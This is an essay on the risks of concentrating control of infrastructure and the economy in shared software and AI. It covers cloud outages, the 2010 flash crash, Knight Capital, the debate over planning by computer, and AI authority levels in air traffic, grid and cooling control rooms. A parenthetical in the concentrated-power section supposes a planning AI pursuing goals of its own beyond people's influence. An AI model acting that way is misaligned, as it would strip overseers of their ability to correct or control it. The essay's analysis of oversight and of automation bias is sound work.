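The best-known estimates of losses from the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages measure different things. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube estimated that the Amazon outage caused between $38 million and $581 million in insured losses. The lower figures for Amazon don't show that its outage did less harm overall, because insurance covers only a small part of such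 losses and often starts to apply only several hours into an outage.

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group preliminarily estimated losses from the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion. Spread over Microsoft 365's roughly 430 million users, that is about $16 each, or about half an hour's work at $30 an hour. The total therefore depends heavily on how much working time people lost. Someone who answered an email on Saturday instead of Friday may have lost almost nothing, while a cancelled operation can cost far more than the staff's wages. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports an analysis that estimated US losses from the Microsoft outage and several others at over $6 billion in total. That is hard to compare with the $7 billion estimate, which covers one outage in many countries. All these figures indicate the order of magnitude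 at best.

### For and against a few large suppliers

Large suppliers can afford engineers around the clock, spare data centres and quick security updates. A large cloud provider would probably have installed the patch that the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed. The suppliers' records are also fairly good. AWS lists seven major failures between August 2019 and October 2025, five of them in Northern Virginia. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* reports that Microsoft 365 was available for 99.526% of the first quarter of 2026, its lowest figure ever and equivalent to about ten hours of downtime. Many small organisations would probably do worse with their own servers, but this is hard to prove because few publish figures.

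A shared supplier can reduce each customer's downtime and still make outages harder to handle, because all its customers lose service at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run their own email, and each loses it for 30 hours a year at random times. On average, three or four are without email at any moment, and their neighbours can help them. If all 1,000 move to one supplier that fails for 10 hours a year, each hospital loses email for a third as long, but they all lose it at the same time. If neighbours can cover for 20 hospitals at once, the other 980 have no help. The same trade-off would arise if many control rooms used one AI model.

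Suppliers also bear only part of the cost of an outage. Ehsan (2026) puts the possible cost to Microsoft of the November outage at nearly $500 million in *We Let the World Down*. If that and the $7 billion estimate are both roughly right, Microsoft would bear about 7% of the loss. Microsoft still has a strong reason to avoid outages, since customers may leave, but society as a whole has a stronger one.

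Buying everything from two suppliers would be expensive, and it works only if customers can switch between them, as Exchange Online's unused second gateways show. Most organisations seem better off using a large supplier and keeping a modest independent fallback, such as a paper phone list and a few machines with different software, than running everything themselves. The case for this is weaker for emergency services and hospitals, where a few hours without a shared system can do lasting harm and the usual fallback is a neighbouring organisation that may have lost the same system.

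### What regulators require

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, and they cover finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they depend too much on one supplier, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. The recommendations aren't binding, but as a last resort national authorities can make financial firms stop using a supplier. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day, for up to six months.

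Britain's rules for suppliers critical to finance also took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test those services against severe but plausible failures, and report serious incidents. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. It had not designated any when AWS failed that October, and members of Parliament asked why. In the United States, such oversight also exists mainly in banking, where regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks.

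Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers, hospitals and energy companies to manage their security risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. A bill introduced in the British Parliament in November 2025 would let regulators designate critical suppliers to services such as health care and energy.

Probably none of these rules would have prevented the three outages, because all three suppliers already tested their software and the faults appeared in cases the tests didn't cover. The rules are more likely to shorten a failure or make customers prepare for one. They are also less strict than the US nuclear regulations for a reactor's protection system. A European bank, for example, has to consider whether it depends too much on one cloud provider, but it doesn't have to use a second.

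## The economy: automated markets and planning by computer

The CrowdStrike, Amazon and Microsoft outages each began at one company that many others relied on. Share-trading programs belong to many competing firms, and none of them controls the market, but they have also failed together. An economy can be automated through markets like this, or by letting a single program decide who gets what, as a single AI controller might. The failures of automated markets are well documented. People have long debated central planning by computer in theory but have very little practical experience with it.

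### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. That autumn, the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint explanation. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a long summary of it.

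Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned.

The company left the selling to a program whose sales target was 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

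Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much at any time. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought, but there were few other buyers, so they sold to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The selling program counted all of this as trading volume. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. The extra selling pushes the price down further and gives the traders more contracts to pass on.

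By 2:45:28 p.m. the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

### Pausing a whole market

According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The pause interrupted trading between high-frequency traders and gave other buyers time to come in. The selling program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while prices were rising, so the size of the sale alone can't explain the crash.

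In the share market, a different kind of pause made things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares used programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but many firms paused at once while the exchanges stayed open, so some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder offers to buy at as little as one cent, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Generators that disconnect to avoid damage can harm the grid in the same way.

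A pause by the exchange avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers together. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling when trading paused, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account. Still, this was only one event, and the price might have turned then anyway.

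US exchanges now apply a similar rule to individual shares. If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, they can normally trade only within 5% of that price, between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at one of these limits for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a share reached a limit. Of these, 10,763 led to a pause, up from 8,787 in 2024.

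Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many different shares. Traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth because some of those shares weren't trading either. A share market can stop for five minutes without much harm, but if a program allocated a country's food and fuel, deliveries would have to continue even while its planning was paused.

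### The dispute over the cause

In 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow airport, and US officials blamed him for the crash (Gandel, 2016). They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea doesn't settle whether his orders caused the crash.

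Lofchie reports in *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* that three professors, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, studied detailed trading data and found it "highly unlikely" that spoofers caused the crash. Like the regulators in 2010, they blamed nervous markets and one badly executed sale. The seller, widely reported to be the fund company Waddell & Reed, said it had not meant to disrupt the market. The professors worried that regulators would pursue spoofers instead of changing how markets work (UC Santa Cruz, 2016).

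The role of high-frequency traders is also in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the three days before. Together with the other short-term traders in the study, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, the researchers concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Their findings are not fully independent support for the regulators' account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators had relied partly on an early version of the paper.

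The evidence favours the regulators' explanation over the one that blames Sarao. If it is right, the flash crash is closer to what Perrow called a system accident than most airline and power grid outages are. The selling program and the high-frequency traders' programs all worked as their owners intended, and the crash came from how they interacted. But the fund company did make one avoidable mistake when it used a program that ignored the price in a volatile market.

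### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012 a fault at one US broker, Knight Capital, disrupted trading in more than a hundred stocks. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that started on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault.

The new code was for a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. On that server, the setting still switched on Power Peg.

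Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again, so when the code ran again in 2012, it kept trading after orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

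Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well. Airbus could return to older software in 2025 because it knew the older version was safe, but Knight's older version was the source of the problem.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. A simple protection system would have compared the orders going out with the orders coming in and cut off the server when they no longer matched.

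Knight's customers could send their orders to other brokers, and Knight merged with a competitor the following year. If a single program allocated the whole economy, its customers would have no other provider to switch to.

### Hayek and Lange

Economists have argued about central planning since at least 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that it could not work rationally. He argued that machines and materials would have no prices unless private owners bought and sold them, so a planner could not tell a cheap way of making something from an expensive one. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything that piled up unsold.

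Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) shifted the argument from calculation to local knowledge. Much of the knowledge that an economy needs, he wrote, consists of short-lived local facts, such as that a machine is standing idle or a ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know these facts, but nobody could collect them in one place in time to use them. Prices make that unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price rises, and users all over the world use less tin without knowing about the mine.

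Lange returned to the question in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. He described the market as a calculating device from before the age of electronics. He accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer and would have to be left to the market. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, since today's prices are a poor guide to conditions in 20 years.

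In his reply, Lange addressed the difficulty of solving the equations, but Hayek had asked how the planner would get the right numbers to put into them.

### One hundred tonnes of steel

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed in 1939 how such equations could guide a plan. Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel for two products:

| | Value of each | Steel for each | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
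| Tractor | 10 | 2 tonnes | At most 30 |
| Pump | 4 | 1 tonne | No limit |

If the plan contains T tractors and P pumps, the planner wants to make

10T + 4P

as large as possible, with 2T + P no more than 100 and T no more than 30.

A tonne of steel produces 5 units of value when used for tractors and 4 when used for pumps, so the planner starts with tractors. Thirty of them use 60 tonnes, and the remaining 40 tonnes make 40 pumps. The total value is 300 + 160 = 460.

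One more tonne of steel would make one more pump, so it would add 4 to the total. This is the shadow price of steel, the value of having one more unit of a scarce input. Need for one more tractor also has a shadow price. That tractor would add 10 but take 2 tonnes of steel away from pumps, for a net gain of 2. With these two prices, the planner can show that no plan does better, because

10T + 4P = 4 × (2T + P) + 2T,

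and this can't exceed 4 × 100 + 2 × 30 = 460.

Shadow prices also let people make decisions without seeing the whole plan. Suppose a workshop wants to build a plough that is worth 11 and needs 3 tonnes of steel. The steel is worth 12 elsewhere, so the workshop should drop the idea. It needs to know only the price of steel, much as Hayek's tin users needed only the price of tin.

Suppose the tractor factory has found a way to make a tractor from 1.5 tonnes of steel but still reports 2. If the planner knew this, 30 tractors would use 45 tonnes, the other 55 tonnes would make 55 pumps, and the total would be 520. A faster computer can't find this better plan, because the figure it receives is wrong. The manager has a reason to keep quiet, since 15 spare tonnes make it easier to meet next month's target. In a market, the factory would have to buy its steel, so at a price of 4 per tonne it would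 save 60 by using the new method. That is the same amount by which the false report lowers the planner's total.

A planner could copy this by charging factories for steel and letting their managers keep part of any saving. For this to work properly, the managers would also have to bear losses when they judged badly. The more of these gains and losses the planner allows, the more the system resembles a market.

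### Cybersyn

People sometimes cite Chile's Cybersyn project as an early attempt to run an economy by computer. Salvador Allende's government, which had taken over many of the country's large companies, started the project in 1971 with the British management scientist Stafford Beer. Telex machines sent production figures from state-owned factories to Santiago, where a program checked them for unusual changes. In Beer's design, the factory received any warning first, and the warning went to a higher level only if the factory didn't solve the problem in time.

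Cybersyn resembled the monitoring screens in a power grid's control room. It did not set prices, calculate a national production plan or send commands to machines. Its own futuristic control room, which most photographs of the project show, was a prototype that never went into regular use.

The telex network was the most useful part of Cybersyn. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn provides some evidence that fast communication helps a government in an emergency, but it did not test Lange's claim, because the computer never replaced the market.

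### Computation

Better computers have greatly weakened the objection that a central plan is too hard to calculate. If an economy has 10 million products and each needs 100 inputs, the plan must include a billion input requirements like those for steel in the example. That problem is very large, but no longer hopeless if an approximate answer is good enough. All-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a factory, are harder to calculate. Airlines face the same difficulty when they reschedule their crews.

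### Missing knowledge and incentives

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI also weakens Hayek's own objection. Their model concerns whether a company's headquarters or its local managers should make decisions. They expect AI to shift decisions to headquarters because it can turn managers' unwritten knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and can process far more of those data than people can. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this.

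In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge could just as well flow the other way. A café chain's headquarters also has unwritten knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and many of the local café's decisions already follow a manual. A café owner with a capable AI might therefore no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also cites a study in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and notes that 40% of US adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

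Both arguments seem plausible for firms, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the industry. We can conclude little from either about a planned economy, and Goldfarb himself doubts that conclusions about socialism follow from a model of a firm. A large retailer plans centrally, but unlike a planner for the whole economy, it can look up the price of steel or diesel in outside markets and can be replaced by competitors if it plans badly.

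AI makes some of Hayek's local facts easier to collect. Sensors can measure how much steel a tractor uses, and a program could detect that one factory needs less than another. This would catch the manager in the example, if the sensors work and the manager can't tamper with them. AI helps less with facts that don't exist until somebody tries something, such as whether customers would like a new kind of pump. A central AI could run its own experiments, but it would need a way to judge the results. In a market, people judge them by choosing how to spend their own money.

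The problem of incentives is harder to remove. In a 2020 paper on AI and economic policy, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued that without a market, people have little reason to reveal or create useful information, however good the computer is. If a program supplies each clinic according to how much it used last month, clinics will soon learn to use up whatever they have, and the program's past data will no longer describe how they behave. Better AI may detect some of this, but the clinics can use AI too. If AI also ran the factories, there would be fewer managers to hide information, but hospitals, regions and households would still have reasons to exaggerate their needs.

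### Concentrated power

The planner in the steel example had to decide that a tractor was worth 10 and a pump 4. No calculation can settle these values, because they depend on whose needs count for more. In a market, many buyers set them together, although richer people have more influence. Under a central plan, whoever sets them for everyone can also deny steel to a newspaper or a political opponent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

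Better AI makes this objection stronger. An inefficient planner has to leave many decisions to other people, because it can't keep up with them. A very capable one doesn't, and the better it works, the harder it is for anyone to justify keeping a costly alternative. (Whether people could still influence such an economy if the AI pursued goals of its own is a separate problem.)

Goldfarb thinks AI could instead spread power if many people have access to it and several companies compete to supply it. He adds that this would bring other dangers by making it easier to carry out cyberattacks and acquire advanced weapons. His condition about competition is important here because a single AI controller for the economy would have no competitors.

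A government could limit the danger by using such a program only as an adviser. Hospitals, for example, could use it to share scarce medicines while doctors remained free to overrule it and buy elsewhere. The plan would be less efficient in theory, but a wrong figure would do less damage, and the people who noticed it could act without asking permission.

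## What AI is allowed to do in control rooms today

AI's main role in control rooms today is to advise people, who can overrule it. An American air traffic tool suggests routes, and researchers are testing programs that would suggest how grid operators should respond to storms. In a few places, such as data centre cooling plants, AI already adjusts equipment without a person approving each change.

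The danger from a mistake depends partly on what stands between the program and the equipment. The table shows four levels of authority a program can have, with a power line close to overloading as the example.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Advises | The program suggests moving 50 MW to another line, and an operator decides whether to do it. |
| Acts after approval | The program prepares the switching commands and sends them once an operator confirms. |
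| Acts within fixed limits | The program moves up to 50 MW by itself, and a separate controller refuses anything more. |
| Acts freely | The program decides which lines, power stations and customers to switch, and nothing else can refuse. |

Most AI in infrastructure is at the first level, and the cooling systems are at the third. No power grid, commercial reactor or air traffic control system is publicly known to have AI at the fourth.

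An ordinary relay also acts without approval, but engineers know exactly what current will make it open. It is much harder to predict how a model trained on data will respond to an unusual reading, so the limits on its actions have to come from outside the model.

### One suggestion from SMART

The FAA started using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) around Washington on 21 September 2026. Air Space Intelligence, a fairly small company, built it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. MeriTalk reports that the company is also supplying the new traffic-flow system that SMART connects to.

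Suppose storms are moving towards a busy route into Washington. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes the path that a suggestion takes:

1. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts where congestion will develop.
2. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward a recommendation, for example to send some flights another way, to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
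3. The command centre sends the recommendation to the air traffic control facilities concerned.
4. Managers at each facility decide whether to follow it.

Controllers then handle the flights as usual and remain responsible for keeping them apart. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls the tool a planning layer. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. A bad suggestion would therefore most likely delay flights or send too many towards one block of airspace, and controllers could still hold some of those flights on the ground.

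The FAA said that by 10 November SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours saved in total. The number of flights is too small to reveal rare mistakes. It also covers only accepted suggestions, so we can't tell from it how many suggestions staff rejected, or how many they accepted but should have rejected.

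### The dispute over the rollout

On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident (AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). Four days later, 23 House Democrats requested an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*).

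The FAA extended SMART to all 22 regional centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, defended the expansion before a House subcommittee on 1 December. He said that airlines and others had asked to try the tool on routes outside the capital region, and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project. He did not name any benchmarks when a member asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

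The controllers' union said it had not taken part in the "design, testing, or implementation" of SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. In a letter, lawmakers also mentioned reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who had warned about safety (CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*). The FAA declined to comment on the letter.

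The critics in Congress are right about the procedure. The trial expanded nationwide after 50 of its 90 days, with no published standard for success, so it is hardly evidence that the tool was ready. Some of their fears do seem exaggerated for a tool that can't send a command to an aircraft, and which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called essentially "dumb AI". The critics also have a political reason to object, since they are Democrats facing a Republican administration.

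Airlines may also find it harder than controllers do to refuse SMART's suggestions, because those suggestions come from the agency that controls their departures. Bedford told the Senate earlier in 2026 that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself "rather than rely on commercial airlines to simply schedule however they want".

### Forecasts, tree branches and a billion simulations

Electricity companies use AI mainly for forecasts, inspections and customer service. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, Con Edison in New York City uses it to look for equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation near its equipment. The program never operates a switch, but its analysis could prevent serious failures, since trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout.

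The US Energy Department is paying for more ambitious tools through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year, across all fields. One of its goals is to make decisions about connecting new customers and power stations to the grid up to 100 times faster, according to POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*.

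Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading a three-year, $14.2 million project towards that goal. A conventional program calculates the flows on a grid by starting from a guess and correcting it until the numbers fit the laws of physics. Brookhaven's method trains a model on grid data to predict the result directly. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* gives the target as a billion simulations of new demand per day. At that speed, a program could check all 50 million pairs of failures on a grid with 10,000 elements in a little over an hour, which would help operators prepare for more than one failure at a time.

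The laboratory's related tool, GridSearch, looks for places where data centres could connect cheaply. Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI scientist, claims speed-ups of up to 1,000 times (R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*). This is a sensible place to try such a model, because if it recommends the wrong site, engineers can find the mistake in a slower study before anyone builds anything. An operator who relied on such a prediction during a storm might have no time to check it.

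Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services on AI tools for grid control rooms. AZoM reports that they will test AI in the laboratory's own control room, on problems such as which lines to switch off during a wildfire. Language models sometimes produce made-up facts, so the researchers plan to combine machine learning with explicit rules about how electricity behaves.

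The laboratory wants the AI to inform human decisions. But data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, and Todd Hay, one of the laboratory's engineers, points out that people can't work that fast. Equipment has to respond automatically, because the event is over before anyone can read the AI's advice. The AI's role would be to help engineers choose the equipment's settings beforehand.

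### New York's inventory

Regulators don't yet know how much authority AI has in the companies they supervise. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The companies must also disclose their procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted standards for managing AI.

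The order covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the list would include both a chatbot and a program that operates valves. The list will be much more useful if it records what each program can do without approval. The companies must then report twice a year, and the commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked his state's regulator for a similar review that would include the level of human oversight (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

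The research institute EPRI is developing a common way to describe these differences. Its SAFERai.power initiative will produce a framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and templates for suppliers and utilities to document the risks. T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations have joined, including grid operators, the reliability body NERC, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The suppliers know their products best but also have an interest in a test their products can pass.

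### Reactors

Nuclear regulators treat autonomy as a main factor in how much evidence an AI system needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI (2023) has its own scale of autonomy, from systems that give people insight to systems that make decisions with no human intervention. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It applies existing nuclear safety principles to AI and asks developers to consider how independently a system acts and what would happen if it failed.

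Under these principles, an AI program that searches documents needs far less scrutiny than one that moves control rods. The Diablo Canyon plant in California has introduced a generative AI tool that helps staff find technical records.

Research is moving towards the second kind. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership with the Energy Department that is using AI to automate reactor control. This work is with national laboratories, and none of the three countries is known to have approved a trained model to control a commercial power reactor.

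The US rule that protection must be separate from control might make it possible to allow AI control of a reactor. An AI program could adjust the reactor's power during normal operation, while a conventional protection system could intervene if the program made a mistake, as it already does for ordinary control equipment. Letting AI replace the protection system would be much harder to justify, because regulators can't yet assign reliable failure rates even to conventional software.

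### Cooling without asking

The best-documented case of AI acting without an operator approving each change is at Google's data centres. In 2016 a program there recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and entered. They found this too much work, so Google let the program change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao of DeepMind and Google describe the result in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

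Every five minutes, the program takes readings from thousands of sensors. It predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and picks the one that should use the least energy without breaking the safety limits. The program checks its choice against limits written by the operators, and the building's own control system then checks it again. If the program calls for cooling water at 25°C and the limit is 20°C, the building's system rejects the change and the pumps keep running on the old setting.

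The program also discards actions whose effects it predicts with too little confidence. Operators can take back control at any time, and conventional rules take over if the AI stops. Google kept the program within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. Google reported energy savings of about 12% at first and around 30% after some months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings of about 9% and 13% in a later experiment at two commercial sites.

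In early 2022, an AI program from the engineering company Yokogawa operated the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. Staff had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage the task. The companies tested the program in a simulator and had operators check its suggestions before letting it control the valves.

These cases show that AI can control real equipment safely when the limits are easy to write down and a simpler system can take over. A data centre also warms up over minutes, which leaves time to switch to the simpler system. A whole grid is harder to control safely because actions that are each within limits can be dangerous in combination. In Spain in 2025, operators switched on more lines to damp oscillations, a standard measure that also raised the voltage. A controller that checked each switching command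 separately might have approved them all.

### The rules so far

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance tells operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the plant can keep operating if the AI fails. It also says that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions there.

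It recommends sending data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. A program that only receives data can still give bad advice, but it can't accidentally reset a controller the way a business computer did at the Hatch nuclear plant in 2008.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems in infrastructure will apply only from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They cover AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can understand and override its output and stop the system. They must also make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

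The term "safety component" leaves a gap, because a program that only forecasts demand probably falls outside these duties, even if the operator's whole plan for the day depends on it. Air traffic control isn't on the list, because aviation has its own safety law. A European version of SMART might therefore avoid the Act's high-risk duties.

### Whether advice stays advice

All these arrangements assume that the person in charge will notice bad advice. But Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are poor at supervising automation, and later experiments support her argument.

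In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

Professionals do better than students, but even experienced ones can be misled by wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

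People also reject good advice. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, showed air traffic controllers suggestions that supposedly came from a computer. Some were actually recordings of each controller's own earlier solutions, and the controllers rejected about a quarter of those. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about prescriptions, often because most of the warnings were unimportant.

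People override control-room tools that make suggestions anywhere from rarely to nearly always, and the rate alone doesn't show whether their supervision works. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and staff reject 50, an override rate of 5%. Careful staff might reject all 20 wrong suggestions and 30 that were fine. Staff who rejected 50 at random would catch only one wrong suggestion on average. To tell the two groups apart, the FAA could insert wrong suggestions into simulator exercises and count how many the staff catch.

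The three stages of human review for SMART are also not fully independent. According to the FAA's fact sheet, everyone will share a single picture of weather and traffic. If that picture shows a storm in the wrong place, the specialists, the command centre and the local managers may all make the same mistake. If the stages were independent and each missed one bad suggestion in ten, only one in 1,000 would get through. Errors in the shared picture could let more through. A local manager who looks at a separate weather radar provides a better check than a second person looking at the same screen.

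People's skills can also fade when they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop. The result is still a warning for control rooms, where an outage would force staff to work without the tool at short notice.

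Dependence can grow even if staff stay alert and keep their skills. The FAA hopes that SMART will create capacity for new airlines and other aircraft. If it does, airlines will schedule more flights, and planners will have to manage them without SMART whenever it fails. Britain had this problem in 2023, when typing in flight plans by hand was far too slow for the traffic its software had made possible. Lawmakers have asked the FAA what would keep air traffic control reliable during a SMART outage. The safest answer would be to limit the extra traffic to what staff can handle without the tool, but the FAA would then lose some of the added capacity it wants.

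## One model in many control rooms: shared errors and the limits of testing

Suppose that operators let AI run equipment rather than only give advice, and that the AI has no aims of its own. In the simplest case, one model is trained once and copied, along with its faults, into the control rooms for electricity, phones, water, fuel and payments.

### Five services

Suppose each of these five services has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they have separate controllers that fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is

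(1/100)⁵ = 1 in 10 billion.

If a single controller runs all five and its fault stops them all, the chance is 1 in 100.

| | Five separate controllers | One shared controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected service failures in 100 years | 5 | 5 |
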